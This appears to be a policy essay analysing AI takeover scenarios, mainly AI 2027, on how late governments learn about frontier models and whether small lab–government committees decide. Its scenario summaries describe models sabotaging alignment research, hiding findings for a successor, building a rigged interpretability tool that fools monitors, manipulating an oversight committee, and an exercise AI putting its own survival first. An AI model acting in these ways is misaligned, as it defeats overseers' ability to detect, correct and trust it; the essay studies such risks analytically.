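# Late-informed governments and joint lab–government committees in AI takeover scenarios

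## The two claims, and how to test them

Some detailed scenarios of an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people hold decisive control over the world, start from the same political situation. A company has built a model far more capable than anything it sells, and the public does not know. The company has briefed the White House, but the president of the United States needs months to grasp how far ahead the model is. By then the company is using the model to build its successor, and a handful of officials and executives must decide whether to go on. The best known of these scenarios, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month until a committee of government and company representatives has to decide whether to keep using a model that may be working against them.

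The gap between the companies' internal models and their public ones is real. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies that were far more powerful than the public ones. By then, an Anthropic mathematician had used one of them, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The stories take a position on a separate question, which is whether officials in Washington had seen such models and what they made of them.

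A delay of a few months matters more when AI research is moving faster. *AI 2027* measures this speed with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a lab's algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. If the multiplier is *m* and officials are *t* months behind, they are missing roughly *m* × *t* months of ordinary algorithmic progress. In the scenario the multiplier is 3 in January 2027 and about 50 by September, so officials who are two months behind miss half a year of algorithmic progress in January and more than eight years of it in September. Overall progress speeds up less than that, because the multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which the scenario credits with about half of past gains. Someone who doubts these multipliers can still believe that the government learns late, but will worry about it much less.

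### Lateness and the committee

The stories make two claims. The lateness claim is that the officials who would have to act learn important things about frontier AI well after the company does. The committee claim is that a few officials and executives then decide together, and that nobody else has an effective say.

The summary of AI 2027 combines the two claims: the public is unaware of the best capabilities, and so a small group of company leaders and officials makes the pivotal decisions with little oversight. That causal link is reasonable, but either claim can hold without the other. A government that learns everything on the first day may still settle the matter privately with the company. Something close to this happened in June 2026, when OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, initially limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the federal government had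 vetted, as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts. Within weeks, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), the newest models of both OpenAI and Anthropic had received government approval before wide release, so officials knew about them before the public did. A government may also learn very late and then act alone, by order or by statute, without involving company executives.

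The remedies differ too. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants any attempt to restrict a model to be accompanied by mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and congressional overrides. Disclosure would help a government that learns too late, but checking a committee that already knows everything and answers to no one requires the courts or Congress. A slow government is not inevitable in the scenarios either. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has the US government react somewhat more competently.

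### The companies, the models and the government

A lab is a company that develops frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead among US labs. It also counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as developers of frontier models.

Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model inside the company, before or without releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because the model is already in use and producing value, but only for the organisation that made it. Staff may have it write code, design experiments or help train the next model. They often use it with fewer safeguards than customers get, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. They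 may also give it permissions that no public chatbot has, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch a training run. Anthropic described an example in an August 2026 risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), employees were heavily using a model known only as Model 2 for coding, agentic work and data generation, and the company had no plans to release it.

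Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will always exist inside a company first, and that labs racing one another have reasons to release less as their models improve. The claim that governments will be informed late depends largely on this argument. Outsiders learn about a released model whether or not its maker wants them to, because users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. None of this happens with a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper contrast internal AI use with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit their trial protocols to the regulator before testing starts.

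A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. This is different from misuse, in which a person uses a working system to do harm. In *AI 2027*, misalignment arises from ordinary training, which mostly rewards success at hard tasks and can check honesty only in narrow areas, so the model that scores best is one that is good at seeming honest. Stix and colleagues use the word "scheming" for AI systems that pursue misaligned goals covertly and strategically. Scheming makes it harder to measure how late governments are informed. The information lag is the time between a lab learning something important and the relevant officials learning it. A scheming model would also delay the lab's own discovery, and the lag does not include that delay.

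The executive branch consists of the president, the White House staff and the departments and agencies under them, and is separate from Congress and the courts. The National Security Council brings together the president's senior security officials. RAND, a research organisation, runs role-playing exercises based on the council's Principals Committee, in which players diagnose an AI crisis, debate courses of action and recommend one to the president, who is free to ignore the recommendation. The Defense Department matters mainly as a customer, since it can write conditions into its contracts with labs. Congress passes laws, controls spending and can compel people to testify, but to use these powers its members need some idea of what to ask about.

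### Five routes by which officials find out

The simplest route is a voluntary briefing, where the lab picks the day, the audience and the emphasis. *AI 2027* suggests the lab has a motive to be fairly open, because the executive branch is more or less the only actor able to stop the company, and might find out anyway and be displeased. Sometimes a lab goes further and tells the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had alarming hacking abilities and gave access only to selected organisations, more than 40 according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

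Officials can also find out for themselves, by testing models or gathering intelligence. CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department, does most of the testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that the centre would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. It already had similar arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web pointed out that the labs take part voluntarily and that the centre had fewer than 200 staff and no statutory authority. An executive order in June kept participation voluntary, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarises it as letting developers give the government early access to certain models for up to 30 days. A test triggered by release would never be run on a model like Model 2, which isn't released.

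A legal reporting requirement means, at least on paper, that a lab can't choose whether to report. California's SB 53 gives labs 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both laws also call for quarterly summaries of internal use. But Kwon and Casper note that the obligations depend on whether a lab uses a model "extensively", which neither law defines, and that no one independently verifies what labs submit. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds it still unclear what specific information a lab owes about such models, and proposes four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Both are also state laws, and a report to a state agency does not by itself inform the White House.

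The news can also reach the government through the press. An insider who leaks decides alone what matters and when to disclose it, usually with an incomplete view of the company. Unlike the quieter routes, a leak reaches members of Congress, rival companies and foreign governments at the same time as the president. So how the news arrives can also affect the committee claim, because it determines how many people are in a position to object.

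Last, something can go wrong that outsiders notice. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Mills attributes the break-in to unreleased models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) likewise connects that summer's hacks by OpenAI's escaped agents to a secret unreleased model. Officials can learn from such an accident that a model exists and, at the same time, that its maker has lost control of it.

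### What officials may learn

"The government learned late" can mean at least three things. Officials may have been late to learn that a capability existed, what it implied, or that something had gone wrong, and they can learn these things years apart.

The Mythos announcement shows the difference between a capability and its implication. The model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic also explained the implication, which was that other companies would have comparable models within six to 18 months, so defenders had about that long to prepare. An official could understand the capability without taking the implication seriously. Tests, briefings and required reports convey facts about capabilities and failures fairly well, but they mostly do not convey implications. Someone in government has to work those out, and that person may be busy with other crises or may find the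 conclusion too much like science fiction to repeat in a meeting. *AI 2027* is mostly about this kind of lateness. Its president sees an early version of the decisive model months before the administration understands what the model means.

A disclosure law would therefore help less than hoped if the bottleneck is understanding the implications. The labs are not always sure of the implications either. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models' capabilities.

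Lateness also should be defined by missed choices rather than elapsed time. Here, officials learn late when a choice they had the power to make has passed before they knew about it. Ten months of ignorance may be harmless if nobody did anything irreversible in the meantime, while two weeks might be too long with a multiplier of 50. This definition should be settled before looking at any history. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research by David Collier and James Mahoney, traces many disputes about case studies to disagreement over what the outcome was supposed to be.

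### The questions, and the choice of cases

In *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences*, George and Bennett recommend structured, focused comparison, in which researchers write general questions that follow from the research objective, ask the same questions about every case, and ignore the rest of each case. Alexander George and others developed the method partly to discourage decision-makers from relying on a single historical analogy, a common temptation in debates about AI, where the Manhattan Project is usually the first comparison people make.

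The questions here are these:

- Who learned what, by which route, and how late?
- Who decided?
- Who could overrule them?

In testing whether a government learned late, it matters which official learned. A tester in the Commerce Department, a cabinet secretary and the president are all "the government", and the tester can know something long before the president does. That gap may be shrinking: PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials of the testing centre, now known as CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In testing who decides, one has to distinguish a body that votes from a body that advises, even when the same people sit on both. The power to overrule also has to be usable. Congress can in principle undo almost any executive decision by statute, but not one it has never heard of. Nor can it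 easily judge decisions made under rules it cannot read, such as the voluntary AI testing framework that, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalised in August 2026 and did not publish.

The historical cases are the atomic bomb, the warrantless surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. The first two were secret. Recombinant DNA is included because the argument over it took place largely in the open.

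Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how studying only successful cases can mislead. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, found that all of them kept labour weak, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted statistically for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world, it accounted for only 7 percent, and the relationship was slightly negative. The earlier studies had left out the many countries that repressed their workers and stayed poor.

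Secret programmes would bias this test in the same way. Secrecy means telling few people and letting few people decide, so a sample of secret programmes would support both claims almost by definition. George and Bennett call such cases most-likely cases, where a theory should hold if it holds anywhere. Finding that the claims hold there would be weak evidence for them, though finding that they fail would count heavily against them. Recombinant DNA is closer to a least-likely case, so if officials were informed late or a small group decided even then, that would lend the stories considerable support.

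Three historical cases and three episodes from 2026 are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often governments learn late. George and Bennett call this kind of preliminary study of a relatively untested idea a plausibility probe, and they warn against using the label as an excuse for easy tests. The cases also differ from the stories because in both secret programmes the government itself held the secret. Most of the people who learned late were therefore inside the state or in Congress, and no lab was keeping anything from the president.

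## AI 2027: who in government knows what, and who decides

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to do research at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he wrote a shorter AI scenario that got many things wrong but correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. His co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, volunteered to rewrite their material. Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

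The stated goal of AI 2027 is predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next, then scrapped the draft and started over until they had one they found plausible. Up to the end of 2026, they could mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI starts to speed up AI research, and they warn that their uncertainty grows substantially. Trends cannot show what a president will do with a briefing, so for that they had comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of AI governance experts, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play governments, companies or AIs.

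In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session of this kind that the team ran after publication. A dozen people took part, including two who played the US president and his chief of staff and one who played the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to settle its values. The result was bad for the humans, because the AI would put its own survival first if it had to choose. Exercises like this are a reasonable way to find moves that nobody would think of at a desk. They are poor evidence that a small group would make the decisions, because a game with a dozen players almost guarantees that outcome. The format also makes it unlikely that the president would be the last to hear what is happening, because his player is at the table from the first round.

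### January to May 2027: the briefings

In late 2026, before the story's decisive year begins, the Defense Department starts contracting OpenBrain directly for cyber work, data analysis and research. Kokotajlo and colleagues specify an Other Transaction Authority agreement, a flexible kind of federal contract that avoids much of the usual procurement process. They say in a footnote that they aren't at all confident in this detail and chose it to be concrete. The government later exercises most of its control over the company through this contract.

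In January OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research. The safety team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection. The company decides not to release it. About 250 people know what it can do, not counting the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years. Of the 250, 200 work for OpenBrain, but only ten of those work on alignment, the effort to give a model the goals its developers intend. The other 50 are government officials: 15 at the White House, ten each at the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA, and five at the AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce Department's testing centre was then called. None of the 250 is from Congress.

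In February the company presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute. The officials are most interested in its hacking ability. The model is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can run at once, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone raises the possibility of nationalising the company, and a staffer writes a memo giving the president options from business as usual to a full takeover. The president defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who tell him that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He instead adds security requirements to the company's Defense Department contract, but they come too late to stop Chinese agents from stealing the model.

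The president learned of the choice while he could still make it. He had the most drastic option in front of him in writing, and he turned it down on the advice of people from the industry concerned. The security measures came late because China moved faster than a contract amendment, and an earlier briefing might not have changed that.

By May the president and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, the model that automated coding at OpenBrain in March. They agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board, is probably imminent, but disagree about the implications. The news spreads slowly through the rest of the government. Most politicians, academics and journalists still underestimate the pace of AI progress, partly because few of them have seen the newest models and partly because it sounds like science fiction. The contract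 now requires security clearances for anyone working on the models, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their places in the process because of fears that they might become whistleblowers.

British officials know nothing about Agent-2 or Agent-3. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it had defined deployment as external deployment only, so it doesn't have to share models it keeps in-house.

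### June to October: the reassurance and the leak

In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of its internal model. Its American rivals see that they are losing and push for immediate regulation to slow it down, but they fail because OpenBrain already has enough support from the president. Early briefings helped the company, because the executive branch has known about the project for five months and has had time to come to support it.

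In August the administration finally grasps how much AI is speeding up research. When AI made research two or three times faster, officials found it easy to think of this as like hiring good assistants, but research is now about 25 times faster. The White House wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last Chinese spy. It draws up plans to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to give rival companies' datacentres to OpenBrain. It also asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacentres. A much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and agrees with the company on an emergency shutdown system.

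About two months before the leak, the president also asks whether the AIs are really on America's side. He is used to people who flatter him and later betray him, and he wonders whether the AIs might be doing something similar. OpenBrain reassures him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient, though its own safety team could not have vouched for that. In April the team had seen Agent-3's fabrications and cover-ups become less frequent during training, but could not tell whether the model had become more honest or better at lying. Its attempt to verify that the model was aligned was inconclusive. OpenBrain's answer is misleading, and no one else could have given the president a better one.

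Agent-4 arrives in September. When Agent-3 tests it, adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment tasks, as one would expect if the model had been sabotaging that work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it is often processing ideas of deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The alignment researchers circulate an internal memo and ask OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. Nobody in the story takes the memo to the White House. Military and intelligence personnel have worked on OpenBrain's security team since February, but their first priority is preventing theft.

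In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress subpoenas administration officials, company executives and members of the alignment team. European leaders accuse the United States of creating rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause.

### What the president knew, and what he didn't

In AI 2027, the president hears about each new capability within a month or two of the company learning of it, but he learns late of the evidence that the models may be misaligned. Congress, allied governments and the public learn of almost everything late.

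| Who | Agent-2 (January) | Agent-3 (March) | Evidence against Agent-4 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| President and advisers | February, company briefing | By May, company briefing | October, after the press leak |
| Congress | No briefing in the story | July, from the release of Agent-3-mini | October, press leak |
| British government | No briefing in the story | August, limited access | October, press leak |
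| Chinese leadership | January, spies; stolen copy in February | Before the end of August, last spy | October, press leak |

In AI 2027, secrecy rules keep information from US legislators far more effectively than from the Chinese government, whose officials discuss their contingency plans with more urgency than the Americans do. China learns of the plans for Agent-4 before it loses its last spy. This forecast makes the secrecy harder to defend on national security grounds, though it could be wrong about the spies.

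The last column depends on Agent-4 being caught. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would have caught a model like it, since by that point it is somewhat superhuman at the kind of work involved. If nobody catches it, there is no memo to leak, and officials stay unaware of the misalignment indefinitely. The company would be unaware too, so this would not count as an information lag. For readers who think labs will be worse at detection than OpenBrain, the October crisis is an optimistic part of the story.

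### What a month of delay costs

At a progress multiplier of *m*, an official who is one month behind misses *m* months of algorithmic progress at the ordinary rate. Because *m* changes during the story, the same one-month delay leaves the official much further behind in some months than in others, as a comparison of January, June and September shows.

Computing power, the other half of progress, keeps growing at its normal speed. Overall progress therefore runs at roughly (*m* + 1) / 2 times the normal rate, which gives the last column below. (The authors round more freely, and equate a multiplier of 10 with overall progress at about five times the normal speed.)

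| Month in 2027 | Multiplier | One month's lag, algorithms only | The same lag, counting computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 3 months | 2 months |
| June | 10 | 10 months | 5.5 months |
| September | 50 | 50 months | 25.5 months |

In AI 2027, Agent-2 exists in January and the president learns of it in a February briefing. During that delay of about a month, the lab makes about three months' worth of algorithmic progress. The memo on the misalignment evidence circulates in September and leaks to people outside the company in October. This delay is also about a month, but it is worse because algorithmic progress has sped up, and the lab now makes 50 months' worth, or more than four years', in that time.

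When the multiplier changes during the delay, each month has to count at its own rate. Suppose the delay runs from April, when the safety team first fails to establish whether Agent-3 is honest, to the end of September. The multiplier is 4 in March and 10 in June, so April and May contribute at least 4 months each. June adds 10, July at least 10, August 25 and September 50. The total is at least 103 months, or more than eight years, and September accounts for about half of it.

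AI 2027 notes a limit on this arithmetic. The multiplier measures relative speed, and research runs into diminishing returns. In its example, a field with five to ten years of ordinary progress left would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days at a multiplier of 100, or 37 to 73 days at 50. An official who is a month behind in September could then have missed between two-fifths and four-fifths of the discoveries that remained. So the 50 months may overstate how much progress happened, yet understate how much of the remaining progress was used up.

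The numbers measure how out of date a briefing is, not how many decisions an official has missed. The only important decision that comes up in September is whether to stop using Agent-4, and the company has not made it by the time the memo leaks.

It is unclear how far to trust the scenario's multipliers for research speed. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers the main objection, that algorithmic research needs experiments, experiments need computing power, and more or smarter researchers can't produce more chips. He thinks the bottleneck is real but that the objection overstates it. He argues that running the same researchers faster should help somewhat, and reports that when the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no extra computing power, most said somewhat faster. Those answers are weak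 support for a 50-fold speedup. The scenario does already allow for the bottleneck, since 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person, raise the pace only 50-fold. But Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that the progression through 2027 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster. If it ran five times slower, the nine months from January to October would take nearly four years and include a presidential election, so much of the scenario's politics would have to change.

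### The Oversight Committee

During the October crisis, the White House worries that the AIs are misaligned, that a private company is becoming too powerful, and that people are losing their jobs. It responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to set up an "Oversight Committee", a joint management committee on which several government employees sit alongside the company's leadership. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off when employees protest. It then tells the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

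No statute creates this committee, and Congress confirms none of its members. Whether a contract could lawfully give such a decision to a mixed committee is a separate question. AI 2027 gives the votes but not the number of members from each side. The concerned researchers argue for ending all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would lose the lead over China. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

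At this point the story splits. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Two members changing their minds would turn one result into the other, and one of the endings is human extinction. Immense public pressure and the members' own fears about the model tip the vote toward slowing down. So the claim that a committee decides needs some qualification, even in the story that made it famous. The ten members vote only because of a leak, an angry public and a hostile Congress, and these pressures help decide the vote in one ending. OpenBrain's employees have also just kept the White House from choosing their boss.

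After the vote, people outside the committee have little recourse. In the race ending, the safety researchers who lost the argument have no one to appeal to, and neither ending mentions the congressional subpoenas again. Only the president ranks above the committee, and he uses his authority mainly on China. He makes the decisions about war and diplomacy, with the committee advising him. When the Chinese leader offers major concessions for a pause, OpenBrain's leadership asks the president why he would stop while winning, and he nods. In the slowdown ending, he consults the committee, among others, before choosing to pursue outright victory over China.

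### The race ending: Agent-5 and the evidence

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November. With access to the company's messages and email, Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people. It can predict what evidence would make the committee stop and what would make the members trust it more, so it keeps that evidence from turning up and quickly supplies plenty of whatever builds their trust.

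In an example from a footnote in AI 2027, Agent-5 builds a tool that is supposed to reveal what a model is thinking. The tool gives the right answer in every test case, then falsely reports that the real model's thoughts are harmless. A committee member who asked for proof that the tool worked would see it pass its tests, and people who suspected a trick would sound like conspiracy theorists.

The committee keeps the monitoring system in place, but Agent-5 designed most of it. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring because paying more for a slower and less capable model would be hard to justify. Most members are already inclined to believe what they see because they decided earlier that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is a few months behind. The committee therefore gives Agent-5 more autonomy.

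According to *AI 2027*, the plot would work without superhuman persuasion, even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because the AI has a plausible story that important people already believe and those people have plenty else to worry about.

In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5, and most of them talk to it for hours a day. The officials who had waited longest for information now have more than they can use, but it all comes from the system they were supposed to be overseeing, so faster briefings would not have helped them. AI 2027 calls this probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. In 2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, and the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

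### The slowdown ending: a committee that works

The vote to slow down gives researchers time to investigate Agent-4 before it is shut down. The committee cuts the shared memory through which its copies communicate, so they have to send each other messages in English, which weaker models can read. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. They find that Agent-4 had been hiding its discoveries about how AI systems work in order to use them on its successor. The company then shuts Agent-4 down.

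In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders agree to this in return for a place in the merged project, and the committee grows. It now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, among them the president. It also adopts rules:

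- Any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the goals and principles the AIs should follow, needs sign-off from the full committee.
- Orders that the committee has formally approved take priority over orders from any individual leader.
- The AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every member can read the logs of all interactions with the models, as can the members' staff and AI assistants. Consumers' conversations are exempt.

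These rules are sensible for committee members who do not trust each other. The logs exist to stop one member from getting a superintelligent system's help in plotting against the rest, and the sign-off rule stops anyone from secretly changing the AIs' loyalties. Neither rule benefits people outside the committee, and no judge, legislator or journalist may read the logs.

Outsiders have some influence because committee members worry about how they would react. By March 2028 the current model could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the members support different candidates. They give both major parties the same access. Some do so out of idealism, but they also face an implicit threat that someone will blow the whistle, and they expect that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly to a committee that picked the next president. In the same months they ask their AI whether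 there should be safeguards against the committee becoming too power-hungry, but mostly avoid answering the question themselves.

In September 2028, people at town halls ask the vice president, who is running for president, who controls the AIs. He alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats but gives no details. His opponent says that Congress should control the AIs instead of "an unelected committee". The vice president answers that Congress would be much too slow. This mostly satisfies the public, and he wins easily in November.

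In an appendix, AI 2027 argues that a committee controlling the AIs could not hold that much power for long while leaving democratic politics alone. Sooner or later people would notice and demand control, and the committee would have to give it up or use the AIs to end democracy. The hopeful version depends on disagreement within the committee. Congress could do little if every AI in the government, industry and the military opposed it, but if the committee split, its members could not use the AIs for one side only, and Congress would matter again. In the gloomy version, some members are unscrupulous and others fear what a more open system might reveal about their past. The appendix does not choose between the two. In a Lawfare interview, a co-author said the committee ends up in control of the AIs because it chooses their goals, and that it consists of chief executives and the government,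 "the president in particular".

### Why the authors think it would go this way

OpenBrain briefs the executive branch early because nobody else could stop it. In a footnote, AI 2027 describes Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too far out of the loop. The White House can also help OpenBrain by cutting red tape, assisting with security, overriding state laws and perhaps holding back competitors. Self-interest explains the pattern in the table fairly well. A company with these motives would promptly share news that makes its technology look valuable and delay news that might get it shut down.

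One of the reasons is circular, though. Congress can't stop the company partly because it is uninformed, and the company doesn't inform Congress because Congress can't stop it. When Congress learns what is happening from the leak in October, it issues subpoenas at once. But the committee votes within the same month, too soon for Congress to stop the company. If events moved at a fifth of the story's pace, Congress would have time to hold hearings and pass a law.

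Alexander explains in his post why officials get involved as early as February. He expects AI hacking to frighten people before AI-enabled biological weapons do, because AIs are improving especially fast at coding, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Once a model masters hacking, he expects governments to come under intense pressure to step in. He doesn't expect them to fully nationalise the companies, but thinks the companies will end up in the same category as uranium miners. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos in April 2026 concerned hacking, so this part of the forecast has held up so far.

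Alexander is more pessimistic about the government as a source of caution. He argues that if things move this fast, there will be no time for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation, and the outcome will depend on company insiders: the leadership, the alignment team, and ordinary employees who might revolt. He supposes that the national security establishment could object too, but says that this doesn't seem like something it would do. In the slowdown ending, by contrast, a committee that includes officials votes to stop. Alexander says that these are his own opinions and that the rest of the team may not share them. His remedy is for labs to publish their safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe to use, whether voluntarily or because somebody forces them. He thinks that would raise the number of people examining their plans from tens to hundreds. It would not have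 helped the president in August unless the lab had stated in its published case that the April tests were inconclusive.

### Forecast and recommendation

Kokotajlo and colleagues present all of this as a loose forecast. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They say they are not particularly attached to this version of events and explored many other branches while writing.

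*AI 2027* does not recommend the politics it depicts. The team prefers the choice to slow down to the choice to race, but doesn't endorse many of the actions in either ending, including the one that turns out well. They wrote the race ending first because they found it more plausible, then looked for the likeliest way that people might stay in control from the same starting point. They describe the result as muddling through, with a combination of luck, rude awakenings, intense technical work and virtuous people winning power struggles. In the same month as the scenario, the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* set out Kokotajlo's view that secrecy of the kind OpenBrain practises makes both loss of control and concentration of power more likely. A later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, describes what the team would like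 to see.

In the view of AI 2027, some real companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are aiming for something like its slowdown ending. It adds, based on private conversations with people at the leading labs, that most don't expect to need to slow down at all. It encourages the companies to publish their own ten-page scenarios showing what success is supposed to look like.

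## Other scenarios and forecasts of the government's role

The government in AI 2027 is well briefed on new models but mostly leaves the company alone until a leak forces it to act. Other writers have imagined a government that becomes aware later, takes over completely or behaves more sensibly. Comparing these scenarios helps show which parts of AI 2027 follow from fast AI progress and which parts its authors chose. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sorts its five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and how concentrated the development is. AI 2027 would rank near the top on both, and an author has to settle both before deciding what the government does.

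### Aschenbrenner's national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, ten months before AI 2027. In its scenario, the government starts out knowing almost nothing. Aschenbrenner wrote that there was "no crack team coming to handle this" and that perhaps a few hundred people in the world understood what was about to happen (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). The government later realizes what is happening, and the national security state steps in as the race intensifies. Some form of government AGI project exists by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence" (chapter summary, Stanford Digital Economy Lab website, 2024).

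The best argument for nationalisation is the threat of espionage. Aschenbrenner expected the labs to leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, and a state has a better chance than a startup of keeping out another state's intelligence service. He also expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, which governments don't usually leave to a private board. In AI 2027, the government has the same reasons to act, but the president listens to tech industry advisers and rejects nationalisation.

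In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) compared the essay's forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true, gained support or were on course, but most of the political forecasts had not come true. The labs had not merged voluntarily, Congress had not appropriated trillions, the democracies had formed no coalition, and nobody had invoked the Defense Production Act for a national project. Export controls had become looser. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or the end of the decade. Still, it is some evidence against the view that capable models are enough to make governments act. When the Trump administration did intervene in June 2026, it chose vetting and voluntary testing and left the companies to run the research.

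It is hard to tell whether an unheeded recommendation from Aschenbrenner is also a failed forecast, because he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He had also founded an investment firm focused on AGI. The article cites his figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 percent of GDP at their peaks, about $100 billion today, and notes that this is roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a private datacentre venture. If private investors can fund a project of that size, having the money is no longer enough to put the government in charge.

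The source of funding affects who could overrule the project. If Congress had been asked for trillions, its members could have demanded to know what the money was for, which they don't manage to do in AI 2027. They have no such opportunity when private investors pay for the project.

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) warned that leaders who believe a race for survival will end within a few years can justify almost anything, including nationalising labs, restricting foreign researchers and banning some large models. Much of Kannegieter's case rested on the claim that language models can't reason, which is now outdated, but the political warning doesn't depend on that claim. In AI 2027, fear of a rival two months behind is the main argument for keeping Agent-4 running.

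### What eleven participants thought

Aschenbrenner wrote as if a government project were close to certain, while Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gave a 13 percent chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI". *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour online workshop intended to produce a better forecast than either.

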